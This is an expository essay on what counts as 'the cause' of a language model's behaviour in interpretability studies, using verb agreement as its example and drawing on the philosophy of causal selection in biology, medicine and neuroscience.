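# What Counts as the Cause of a Model's Behaviour in Interpretability and Intervention Studies

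## What conditions stand behind a single output?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, so reading its code does little to explain why it gives one answer and not another. Interpretability researchers therefore record the numbers a network computes along the way, change some of them, and measure what happens to the output. From these experiments they conclude, for example, that one part of a language model "mediates" a behaviour or that a small group of parts "computes" a function. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that these are claims about causal influence, whether or not the researchers describe them that way.

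A single word of output depends on the prompt, a very large number of internal calculations, the parameters learned in training and the text used for training. A large enough change to any of these would produce a different word. In ordinary speech and in most research papers, people nonetheless single out one condition as the cause and treat the rest as background. Philosophers call this causal selection and disagree about what justifies it.

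Subject-verb agreement is a convenient case because it is harmless and easy to score. Mueller (2024) uses the shortest version in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, where a language model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The manager", and the reverse after "The managers". According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models usually choose the right verb form, but their accuracy varies with the particular noun and verb and drops when a clause comes between them. These errors may mean that models rely on many specific word patterns instead of one general rule, a possibility that *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) takes seriously.

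### From two words to a number

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The manager", for example, becomes two tokens. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and does the rest of its computation on these lists, one for each position in the text.

The lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads combine information from earlier positions into the list at a later position. A head can, for example, carry the subject's grammatical number forward to the place where the verb has to come. Each neuron multiplies the numbers at its own position by fixed factors, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Heads and neurons add their results to the running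 list, and the next layer starts from there. The numbers the model computes for a particular input are its activations. The fixed factors are its weights, which are set in training and then stay the same for every input.

After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

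P(token) = e^L(token) / (sum of e^L over all tokens)

The total cancels when one compares two tokens. Write D for the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". Then

P("is") / P("are") = e^D

The logit difference D, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", is a standard measure of behaviour in agreement studies. When D is 3, "is" is about twenty times as likely as "are". When D is 0 they are equally likely, and when D is negative "are" is more likely. D compares only these two words, which are chosen in advance. After "The manager", much of the probability may go to other words, such as "said" or "of", and D leaves them out. A change that raised the logit of "was" without changing the logits of "is" and "are" would not affect D.

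Researchers measure the effect in different ways, and their choice shapes the list of causes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) sums probability over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs, so that the result does not depend on "is" and "are" alone. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), a study of agreement in 29 languages, rescales the logit difference. A score of 0 means that a change inside the network left the difference unchanged, and 1 means that the change moved it all the way to its value for the other subject. The study also uses a broader measure, the rise in the logit of the target form alone. On that measure, the attention heads that mattered were less similar across inflecting languages.

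### Everything the output depended on

Suppose the model prints "is" after "The manager". The most obvious condition behind this output is the wording of the prompt, since adding an "s" to "manager" makes the model prefer "are".

The activations at every layer were necessary too. Each layer works only from what the previous layer passed on, so if an experimenter replaced all the activations at any one layer with those from a run on "The managers", the rest of the computation would be the same as for "The managers", and the model would favour "are". Much smaller replacements can be enough. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, examined Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on sentences with a clause between subject and verb. When they swapped the activations at the noun's position in the early layers, the prediction changed to match the substituted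 noun. Around layer 13, information about the subject's number moves to the final position, where one attention head has a larger effect than any other. Its output points in opposite directions for singular and plural subjects. Later in the same layer, one neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This changed singular verbs to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. In the related model Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure completely flipped the plural cases but only weakened the preference in the singular ones.

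The weights turn these activations into a verb. A positive activation of that neuron favours "are" only because its output weights point towards plural forms; with their signs reversed, the same activation would favour singular ones. The role of the architecture, meaning the network's fixed plan of layers, heads and neurons, is easy to overlook in the two-word prompt, where the noun is the last token. A network with no attention heads could learn from word pairs alone that "is" often follows "manager". It could not use the number of "manager" to choose the verb after "The manager near the windows", because only attention can bring that information to the position of "windows". The architecture also limits the form that internal causes can take. Gemma's neurons are gated, so their activations can grow large in both the positive and the negative direction. Standard neurons lack this range,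 so one of them could hardly do both jobs in the way just described.

A model's output depends on its training data, which shape its weights. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and about 1.6 million weights, on 12,000 artificial sentences each. All the nouns in a training sentence had the same number, as in "the singer by the dancer sings", so the data fitted two rules equally well: agree with the subject, or agree with the nearest noun. Hobbs and McCoy varied only how predictable the subject was from its verb. At an intermediate level of predictability, the models learned to agree with the subject and passed tests in which the two rules give different answers. They did not do so reliably when the pairings were almost random or almost fixed. Since the architecture was the same throughout, the difference came from the statistics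 of which nouns went with which verbs. These results come from small models and artificial sentences, and they do not show how much the same factor matters in a large model. Experimenters can also manipulate ordinary text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied a filter aimed at agreement across an intervening phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", which removed 18.5 per cent of the sentences in a training corpus.

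The last condition is the sampling settings, which govern how software picks a word from the logits. The main setting is the temperature, T. The software divides every logit by T before computing probabilities, so the ratio of the probability of "is" to that of "are" becomes e^(D/T), where D is the difference between their logits. With D at 3, the odds in favour of "is" are about 20 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 4.5 to 1 at a temperature of 2. The software then samples from these probabilities, so it will sometimes print "are". The sampling settings affect the printed word but not D, so whether they count as causes depends on which of the two a researcher wants to explain.

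Each of these conditions can correctly be called a cause. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another when the effect would occur if the cause did, and would not occur if the cause did not. The plural noun passes this test, and so do the activations at each layer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) accordingly counts both inputs and intermediate computations among the causes of a network's behaviour. The test is harder to apply to weights and training data, because it requires knowing what would have been there instead. "Managers" is the natural alternative to "manager", but a trained set of weights has no natural alternative, and the answer may depend on which one is chosen. The random weights from before training would show no systematic preference, while the weights of another well-trained model would probably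 give "is" again.

Separate research traditions study several of these conditions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three groups of methods that analyse the same output with much the same mathematics. One group assigns scores to parts of the input, another to training examples and the third to internal components. All three commonly remove or alter something and measure the change. Their scores do not contradict each other, because each method varies one kind of condition and holds the others fixed.

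### Structural causal models and "do"

A structural causal model is the standard way to write down such dependence. It consists of variables, some from outside the system, and one equation for each variable the system computes. A toy version of the agreement case needs two equations. Let N, which comes from outside, be 0 when the noun is singular and 1 when it is plural. Let S be a signal inside the network and D the logit difference.

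S := 2N − 1

D := −3S

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the other way round. A singular noun gives S = −1 and D = 3, so the model outputs "is". A plural noun gives S = 1 and D = −3, so it outputs "are".

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves the other equations alone. The intervention do(S = 1) replaces the first equation with S = 1 and keeps the second, so D is −3 even when the noun is singular. Someone who observes S = 1 can conclude that the noun was plural, but after do(S = 1) the value of S carries no information about the noun. The equations also have a direction, so do(D = −3) changes neither S nor N.

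A third equation, R := N, shows why the distinction matters in practice. The network computes R but never uses it. R tracks the choice of verb perfectly, so a researcher who looked only for correlations would find it as promising as S. Yet do(R = 1) leaves D unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the "do" notation, arranges causal questions on a ladder, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle, and counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case at the top. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability and argue that evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. For example, R's correlation with the verb does not show that changing R would change D.

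### Why a network is an unusually good subject

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to treat a trained network as a structural causal model. The inputs are the external variables, the activations are the internal ones, and each layer's operations are the equations. Mueller calls neural networks complete causal graphs because their computation graph fully accounts for how any input becomes an output. A researcher with access to a network's weights can record every activation, set any of them to any value and rerun the same prompt as often as needed, whereas an epidemiologist has to guess at unmeasured factors and can seldom assign people to conditions at will. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) contrasts networks with the human brain, where causal intervention this rigorous is not available.

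Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about counterfactual claims, the top rung of the causal ladder, which they consider largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a fixed prompt and a named activation, because running the intervention tests the claim directly. Their caution is more justified when a claim concerns a human concept such as honesty, because nobody knows beforehand which activations, if any, correspond to it.

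The graph is complete only for a single pass through the network, however. The weights appear in it as constants inside the equations, and the training data do not appear at all. Bringing them in takes a larger model, with an equation such as

W := Train(data, architecture, random starting point)

and an intervention on the data then means training again. Hobbs and McCoy could afford that: 32 levels of predictability with ten runs at each make 320 small models. Nobody does the same with a frontier model. Researchers who take the network's own graph as their causal model have thus put some of the conditions into the background before the first experiment.

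### Why the full graph does not name the cause

Even within a single forward pass, someone who knows every equation can list the changes that would have altered the output, but the equations don't identify one of them as the cause. Effect size doesn't either, because swapping the noun reverses the preference completely, and so does swapping all the activations at any one layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes measuring a component's effect from locating a mechanism. Once researchers have specified the network, the inputs and the intervention, the component's effect on the output has one correct value, which an experiment can find. Experiments are not guaranteed to settle whether the mechanism resides in a component with a large effect, because several incompatible accounts may fit the same measurements. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for a model's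 refusal of harmful requests. A successful intervention at one site supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the site is *the* refusal mechanism.

A complete account would be of little use to a reader. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that full explanations of complex causal systems are burdensome, and that people shorten them by naming the conditions closest to the outcome. Interpretability researchers can also shorten them in other ways, and what remains depends partly on which units they count as possible causes, whether single neurons, whole layers or patterns spread over many neurons. The result is often a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular task. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) found that a small fraction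 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, came close to the full model's performance on a basic verb agreement task, and that more complex settings needed substantially more of the network.

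## On what grounds is one condition called the cause?

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that science gives no ground for singling out one condition as the cause of an event. In his view, the real cause is the whole set of conditions that together produce the event. People name one of them anyway, and Mill complained of "the capricious manner in which we select from among the conditions" (quoted in Lauren Ross's *Causal Control*, 2015).

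The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people follow a pattern when they call one condition the cause. They choose a deliberate human act, or something that departs from the normal course of events. In one of their examples, a person drops a burning cigarette on a forest floor and starts a fire. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the cigarette, but people name only the cigarette. On Hart and Honoré's account, this is because oxygen is normal in a forest. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out for safety, a leak of oxygen would be abnormal, and people could well call it the cause of a fire there. Other philosophers call the cigarette a triggering cause and the oxygen a structuring cause, but these labels alone do not explain why the trigger should count as the cause.

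David Lewis's test of counterfactual dependence treats every necessary condition alike, and he declined to look for a pattern in which one people call the cause. "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination," he wrote in 1973. He thought that people single out a cause because they can control it, because they find it good or bad, or simply because they want to talk about it. James Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection*, finds two claims in Lewis's position. The first is that philosophers can describe causal relevance, which belongs to every condition that makes a difference, without mentioning how people select among causes. The second is that causal selection is too unsystematic to be worth a theory. Woodward accepts much of the first claim but rejects the second, because psychologists have since found regular patterns in how people select causes.

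### Causes that vary and causes that only could

Biologists face Mill's problem whenever they say that a gene produces a trait. To make a protein, a cell first uses an enzyme, RNA polymerase, to copy a stretch of DNA into a related molecule, RNA. Without the enzyme there would be no RNA, and a suitably altered enzyme would make RNA with a different sequence. Biologists still treat the DNA as the cause of the RNA's sequence and the enzyme as a background condition.

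C. Kenneth Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, defends singling out DNA as the cause. He considers a population, such as the RNA molecules in a cell, and looks for the causes that actually differ among its members. The DNA sequence differs from case to case, and these differences account for differences in the RNA, so Waters calls DNA an actual difference maker. The polymerase is the same throughout, so it is only a potential difference maker. Changing it would change the RNA, but in typical cells nothing changes it. Which factors vary in a given population is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on a biologist's preferences.

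Which causes are actual difference makers depends on the choice of population, however. For a biologist who compares normal cells with cells that carry a defective polymerase, the enzyme is an actual difference maker. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees that researchers may sometimes be right to concentrate on genes, but denies that Waters has overcome causal parity, the thesis that all the causes of a trait are on an equal footing. Northcott seems right about causes in general. Waters's criterion works better as a rule for one comparison at a time, because once a researcher has chosen which cases to compare, the facts determine which causes differ between them.

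In a loss-of-function study, biologists disable a gene and observe what the organism can no longer do. Janella Baxter (2018), in *When Causal Specificity Is Too Much of a Good Thing*, argues that actual difference making does not explain why biologists single out genes as causes based on such studies. A gene that every healthy animal carries varies only because an experimenter has disabled it. Ablation in a neural network is similar, because the component was active on every input until a researcher replaced its activation with zero.

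### Specificity, stability and proportionality

In the cells of animals and plants, more than one factor varies, so Waters gives a further reason for choosing DNA as the cause, which is its specificity. For him, a cause is specific when it has many possible values and each leads to a different value of the effect. A volume knob, unlike an on/off switch, is a specific cause of loudness. Changing the letters of a DNA sequence changes the RNA in many different ways, whereas removing the polymerase only stops production.

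Woodward's 2010 paper on causation in biology discusses a similar property alongside two others, stability and proportionality. Stability is the range of background conditions under which an effect continues to depend on its cause. In Ross's hypothetical example, vitamin C would be an unstable cause if it controlled scurvy only in people who live in Florida and have a gene for brown hair. Proportionality requires the description of a cause to include all the information that matters to the effect and nothing else. If any red light stops the traffic, "the light was red" is proportional, while "the light was crimson" includes detail that makes no difference.

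All three come in degrees, and researchers can investigate them without first deciding which cause they prefer. It is less clear that scientists use them to pick out the cause. Marcel Weber's *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* (2017) considers the enzymes that attach amino acids to their carrier molecules when a cell builds a protein. A sufficiently contrived set of changes to these enzymes would alter the protein as finely as changes to DNA do. Probably nobody could make these changes, but they are logically and physically possible, so Weber concludes that specificity alone does not set DNA apart.

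Margaret Farrell (2023), in *Causal selection in context*, a preprint that she revised in 2025, collects cases in which specificity does not match the choice of genes as causes. Wood frog tadpoles differ in size by small steps as the density of predators rises by small steps, so predator density is a specific cause that is not genetic. Biologists call Huntington's disease genetic, although the mutation and the disease are each either present or absent, so the mutation gives no fine control over the disease. In phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder, the body cannot break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. The severity of the symptoms follows the amount a patient eats much more finely than it follows the variant of the gene. If specificity decided the matter, biologists would select the diet as the cause, but according to Farrell they select the gene. Ross reports that medicine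 cites the gene and the diet together for PKU. The two philosophers thus disagree about what is selected as the cause of PKU, which any theory of selection would have to explain.

Laura Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (2015) relies on a trade-off between abstraction (leaving out detail) and stability. This would explain why oxygen is not called the cause of the forest fire. An explanation that leaves out oxygen is shorter and applies to almost as many real cases, because forests without oxygen do not occur.

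### Goals first, then facts?

Ross studies how medicine selects the causes of disease. Doctors agree that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that a bacterium causes tuberculosis, and treatments based on these causes work. Arbitrary selection would explain neither the agreement nor the success. She describes selection as a three-step process.

1. Researchers fix a contrast. For a disease, the contrast is usually between having it and not having it, in a living patient.
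2. They keep only the factors that control this contrast, meaning that in some circumstances an intervention on the factor alone would change whether the disease occurs, or how probable it is. Oxygen fails this test for scurvy. Removing oxygen kills the patient, and a dead patient is not a case of health.
3. They compare the remaining factors by the kind of control each one gives. Lack of sleep makes seasonal flu more likely, so it passes the second step, but people still call the virus the cause.

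The virus has the better claim to be called the cause because control over it is specific, probable and stable. Ross, unlike Waters, uses "specific" to mean that the same factor is behind all or most cases of the disease, so acting on it reaches nearly every patient. Control is probable when changing the factor is likely to change the outcome. A light switch that works 99 per cent of the time gives more probable control than one that works 60 per cent of the time. Control is stable when it holds across patients whose bodies and surroundings differ.

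Human interests affect the choice of cause by giving researchers the goal of control. Once they have that goal, Ross argues, there are objective facts about which factors serve it. She does not require that anyone be able to intervene on the cause, since doctors named a mutation as the cause of Huntington's disease without being able to change it in patients. Maria Kronfeldner (2014) discusses the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's view that people pick the causes they can control, and argues that willingness to control, more than ability, often biases people towards one cause. If she is right, two groups with the same knowledge and tools could still name different causes.

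Farrell's main objection is that researchers' goals depend partly on the tools they already have. Geneticists had tools that exploit the way a strand of DNA pairs with a matching strand of RNA, and the questions they asked were partly the ones these tools could answer. Success then encouraged more research of the same sort. She cites Helen Longino's finding that researchers on human behaviour mostly take up work from within their own approach, so that a behavioural geneticist's question is in effect already about genetic causes. Philosophers who survey successful explanations to learn which properties make a cause worth selecting therefore have a biased sample, because it leaves out explanations that nobody has produced.

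Ross anticipates part of this objection. Different combinations of factors cause Parkinson's disease in different patients, and some researchers respond by proposing to divide the disease into several. She therefore calls selection a back-and-forth process. Her central claim survives the objection because it is conditional. Given a goal, which factors serve it is still a matter of fact. But researchers can no longer assume that the goal was independent of the kind of cause they found. Farrell does not conclude that genetic explanations are unjustified.

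### Rare causes and common ones

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, take up the idea that people look for what is abnormal when they judge causes. They try to predict these judgments, and treat "what causal strength really is" as a separate question. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. In one of their examples, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her none to write down a message. When only assistants may take pens, people tend to say the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so when both may take them.

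Their formula for the strength of a cause C is

strength = Pr(C = 0) × necessity + Pr(C = 1) × sufficiency

Here C = 1 means that the cause occurs and C = 0 that it does not. Necessity is the probability that the effect would have been absent without C, with the other factors as they actually were. Sufficiency is the probability that C would bring about the effect when the other factors vary as they normally do. The probabilities of C = 1 and C = 0 represent how normal it is for the cause to be present or absent. The idea is that people judging a cause imagine situations with and without it, and imagine the more normal one more often. They check necessity in the situations without C and sufficiency in those with it.

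Suppose a fire needs both a spark, which has a probability of 0.1, and dry leaves, which have a probability of 0.9, and both are present. If either had been missing, there would have been no fire, so each has a necessity of 1. The spark is sufficient only when the leaves are dry, so its sufficiency is 0.9. The leaves have a sufficiency of 0.1, the probability of a spark.

spark: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

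dry leaves: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

In another example, an alarm goes off if at least one person is in a room. One person is there a tenth of the time and another nine tenths of the time, and today both are there. Each person's presence is sufficient to set off the alarm, so neither's is necessary.

rare visitor: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

regular visitor: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The rare factor is therefore the stronger cause when the effect needs both factors, and the common factor is the stronger cause when either is enough. Icard and colleagues tested whether people rate an abnormal cause lower when either is enough, a prediction they had not found in earlier work. They analysed the answers of 426 people who read stories in which Billy did or did not break a rule, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both Billy and another person,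 his average rating was 5.61 if he broke a rule and 3.37 if he did not. When either person was enough, breaking a rule lowered his rating from 4.18 to 3.25. A further 370 people read stories about rare events instead of broken rules, and the pattern was the same, with smaller differences. The lower rating for a rule-breaker is hard to explain if people simply assign causes by blame, though Icard and colleagues allow that blame may play some part.

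### The best place to intervene

One popular explanation of why people judge this way, which Woodward examines, is that a judgement about what caused a past event also serves as advice about where to intervene next time. Someone who wants another fire should bring a match, because dry leaves will probably be there already. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either one. The match is therefore at least as good a target as the leaves for either goal. When either of two diseases is enough to cause death, preventing the more common one saves more lives, so it is the better target. Both results agree with the formula.

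*Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts this with the hypothesis that people look for relationships they can export to other circumstances. If that were so, people should prefer stable causes, and there is no obvious reason why normality should influence them much. The experiments on rule-breaking and rare events therefore favour the intervention hypothesis, at least for judgements about single events.

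Woodward acknowledges that an intervention can be a good choice for reasons other than rarity, such as ease. Lightning is rare, for example, but nobody can easily produce it. He also notes that the evidence comes mostly from short stories about everyday life, and he sets aside selection in science. An experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard goes against the simple version of the account. Participants watched animations in which a ball went through a gate only if two other balls both got past blockers. When both balls were blocked, either block was enough for failure, so the best way to prevent the failure would be to act on the block that happens most often. Participants chose each block about half the time. Woodward suggests that they may have been thinking about how to reproduce the failure, for which either block would do. This fits the data, but an account that lets the goal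 vary with the result is harder to refute.

Woodward's other difficult case concerns a malnourished person who dies of an infection. Many infections would have killed someone so weakened. Malnutrition is common compared with any one infection, so the formula favours the infection, and doctors usually write the infection on the death certificate. But strengthening the immune system is a better way to prevent deaths than guarding against each infection separately. Woodward knows of no experiment on such a case. He thinks people ought to select malnutrition as the cause, whether or not they do, so he uses the intervention account to criticise ordinary practice as well as to explain it.

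Woodward also denies that a single concept of cause lies behind all these judgements. If a gardener neglects the plants and they die, people say that his failure to water them caused their death. They do not say this of the Queen, although the plants would also have lived if she had watered them. The philosophers Bebb and Beebee worry that if people are right, causation itself depends on human norms. Woodward replies that different causal notions answer different questions. One can ask for the total effect of a change, for its effect along one route with other routes held fixed, or for the best target of an intervention. How often people take a poison does not affect the probability that a dose kills, but it does affect the strength that the formula assigns to the dose. Both answers can be correct, and each is a matter of fact once someone has specified the question.

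### "The manager" and "The managers"

None of these writers discusses verb agreement in language models. The following extends their criteria to that case.

When a single trained model receives "The manager" and then "The managers", the noun's number differs between the two runs, and so do the activations that depend on it, but the weights stay the same. By Waters's criterion, the noun's number and the internal signal are actual difference makers, while the weights are a potential difference maker, like the polymerase. The criterion excludes the unused copy of the number in the toy model, because that copy varies without accounting for any difference in the verb. It does not separate the noun's number from the signal, because the two vary together. If different trained models were compared on one prompt, the weights would be the actual difference maker.

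Specificity in Waters's sense favours the signal over the noun. Grammatical number has only two values in English, but an experimenter can set the signal to any numerical value, and in the toy model each setting gives a different logit difference. The same reasoning favours the sampling temperature, since each temperature gives different odds for the printed word, but few people would call the temperature the reason that a model uses "are" after "managers". The two prompts also produce only two values of the toy signal, so only someone who intervenes has this fine control.

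Judging how stable a cause is requires tests across many sentences. The noun's number affects the verb in a very wide range of sentences, though less reliably when a clause comes between the two. The direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà carried over from English to Spanish is also somewhat stable across languages, though its effect was uneven in Gemma 2 2B.

Proportionality favours the subject's number over the particular noun as the cause. Replacing "manager" with "singer" should not change the preference for "is", so the noun's identity is unnecessary detail. All the activations in a layer contain far more information than is needed to choose the verb, while a single neuron may contain too little if other components also carry the number. A proportional cause would be whatever pattern of activations carries the subject's number and nothing else, and this pattern need not coincide with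 a neuron or a head.

Ross's account starts from the contrast to be explained, here the choice between "is" and "are" in a model that otherwise writes ordinary English. An ablation that leaves the model writing gibberish changes the output without controlling the choice of verb, so it resembles taking oxygen away from the patient with scurvy. Replacing a layer's activations with those from the other prompt does control the choice, as would reversing the signs of the output weights of a neuron that promotes plural verbs. Several factors therefore pass her second step. The subject's number does well in the third, because it operates in nearly all cases of agreement and has its effect across many sentences. Developers cannot decide what users type, but this does not count against it, since Ross does not require that anyone be able to intervene in practice.

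Farrell's objection applies to this field as much as to genetics. Activations are far easier to change than training data, so researchers are likely to ask questions they can answer by changing activations. Most of the causes they report may therefore be activations.

To apply the formula of Icard and colleagues, suppose that three in ten prompts have a plural subject and that the model always has its trained weights. The model outputs "are" only when both the plural subject and the trained weights are present.

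plural noun: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

trained weights: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

The noun is the stronger cause, as most people would expect. But if nine prompts in ten had plural subjects, the strength of the weights would rise to 0.9 with no change to the network. Swapping the noun would still change the toy model's logit difference by 6. So a researcher who reports effect sizes and a person who names "the" cause may disagree without either being wrong about the network. The formula also gives the internal signal a strength of 1, equal to the noun's, because the signal always follows the noun. Icard and colleagues tested only causes that do not depend on each other, so applying the formula to a chain like this one is an extrapolation.

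The best place to intervene depends on the person's goal. A user who wants "are" in one sentence can write a plural noun. A developer who wants correct verbs in everyone's sentences has a problem more like malnutrition. If "singers" or "windows" replaced "managers", the model would still prefer "are" as long as it had its trained weights. Without them, no plural noun would reliably have that effect. On Woodward's reasoning about malnutrition, the developer should treat the weights as the cause, although the formula ranks them below the noun.

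Several of the criteria apply equally to the noun, the attention head that passes on its number and the neuron that promotes the plural verb, because all three lie on a single route to the output. Biologists often face this situation. In *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept*, Ross objects that most philosophical work on selection assumes that scientists select only one cause, when they often select several factors along a pathway. On her model, a researcher could call the noun, the head and the neuron together the causes of "are" and treat the rest of the network as background, which is close to what interpretability researchers do when they describe a circuit.

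## Is the cause the whole system or a part that can be changed?

A whole-system account describes how all the relevant parts of a system together produce an outcome. A lever is a variable that an experimenter can change to reliably alter the outcome, even if that variable doesn't normally vary. A researcher can have either without the other. For example, someone who names the noun, the attention head and the neuron together as causes of "are" may have learned how the network produces the verb, or only where to intervene to change it.

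In the toy model of agreement, the rule that sets the signal S from the noun and the equation D := −3S together give a whole-system account. An experimenter can also set S directly, including to values other than −1 and 1, the only ones a sentence gives it. After do(S = 5), D is −15, and the odds in favour of "are" exceed three million to one. The experiment correctly shows how D depends on S, but no noun sets S to 5, so the network never produces this result without intervention.

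Now suppose that the network spreads the same information over a hundred signals, each of them −1 for a singular noun and 1 for a plural one, and that

D := −0.03 × (sum of the hundred signals)

D is still 3 after "The manager" and −3 after "The managers", but reversing one signal moves D only from 3 to 2.94. Someone who knew these equations would still understand the network fully, yet would find no single part of it where a change had much effect on D.

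### Neurons that "drive" behaviour

Neuroscientists have argued about this at length, partly because optogenetics has given them an exceptionally good way to intervene on neurons since 2005. They genetically modify chosen neurons to respond to light, then switch them on or off in a living animal. Activating certain neurons in the central amygdala, for example, makes a rodent freeze as if it were afraid. Researchers call neurons sufficient for a behaviour if activating them reliably produces it, even in a situation where it is out of place, and necessary if silencing them impedes it.

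Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, accept these results but object to their colleagues' inference that the same neurons explain the behaviour when the animal is acting normally. They trace the inference to the word "drive", as in the finding that a group of neurons in the hypothalamus "specifically drives appetitive behaviors in mice". The word suits a simple reflex, in which each neuron triggers the next. Applied to the whole brain, they argue, it narrows the explanation too much, to the current activity of a few neurons, and leaves out the animal's beliefs and decisions, the rest of its nervous system, and its past.

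Potter and Mitchell base their argument on a distinction between causes that produce an effect and conditions on which it depends. When a ball breaks a window, the ball supplies the force, but the breaking also depends on the strength of the glass. People mention the ball and leave out the glass, much as they blame a forest fire on a cigarette and not on oxygen. Potter and Mitchell think this habit is misleading in neuroscience because the corresponding conditions in a brain differ from cell to cell and keep changing.

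In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the event that starts a process from whatever gave the process its structure. Turning the key is the triggering cause of a car engine's starting, and the car's wiring is a structuring cause. Asking for the structuring cause means asking, in Dretske's words, "what caused C to cause M rather than something else". His later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Dretske wanted to show that the mind helps explain behaviour. He held that biological events trigger behaviour, but that facts about what an internal state represents can explain why those events lead to one behaviour and not another. Philosophers still dispute that claim about representation, but the distinction doesn't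 depend on it.

The neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse applies a related idea to single neurons. A neuron fires when its inputs meet certain conditions, which he calls criteria. These are set by its synapses, the connections through which it receives signals, and by properties of the cell such as its current voltage. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when the total exceeds 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires when at least one is on. If exactly one input is on, an experimenter can therefore make the neuron fire by lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, without changing the inputs. Tse calls this criterial causation.

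Potter and Mitchell concede that the objection that an AND neuron simply has two driving causes where a reflex has one has some merit. But they reply that it takes for granted the arrangement by which those two inputs, and no others, bring about the effect, and that this arrangement is what needs explaining.

Different inputs can also meet the same criterion. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four possible input patterns make the neuron fire, and the cells that receive its output get the same signal each time. A list of exactly which inputs were on would therefore include detail that made no difference. *Naturalising Agent Causation*, an earlier paper by Potter and Mitchell, uses this point to argue that some causal power belongs to larger patterns of activity and not only to their smallest parts.

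*Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, describes a learning experiment that makes the case for structure more concrete. An animal learns that a tone is followed by a reward, and it approaches. The experimenter then pairs the same tone with punishment, and the animal learns to keep away. The auditory cortex sends the same signal as before, but the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responds to it differently. Since the trigger is the same, it cannot explain why the animal now retreats. Mitchell's explanation is that the tone has changed its meaning, but he also holds that the meaning of a pattern "just is the causal effects it has in the system". If so, citing the meaning adds no further cause to the arrangement of connections, though it may describe that arrangement better.

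Potter and Mitchell think that controlling a behaviour shows only that experimenters have found a stimulus to which the system reacts in a particular way. Even mapping every such stimulus would not be enough for them. They mention a fruit fly project that stimulates one brain region after another and records the consequences to build an "effectome", a model of what each part of the brain drives when active. This map would capture some of the structure, because the strength of one region's effect on another depends on the connections between them. But it would not explain how the connections came about, and it could go out of date when the animal learned something or its state changed.

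### Does the search have to start with a trigger?

In the same Transmitter piece, Aliya Rumana, a philosopher at the University of Texas at El Paso, agrees with Potter and Mitchell that neuroscience is too fixated on triggers but thinks they overestimate the problem. Researchers seldom discover a neuron's criteria by altering its structure, because nobody can yet do that finely enough. Instead, they vary the task and watch how the neuron responds. People who judge the field by its optogenetics and brain lesions therefore underestimate how much it already studies criteria. Rumana also doubts that criteria should count as causes in the same sense as firing. In her view, a neuron's criteria explain how an animal is able to perform a task, and its firing explains how the animal performs it on a given occasion.

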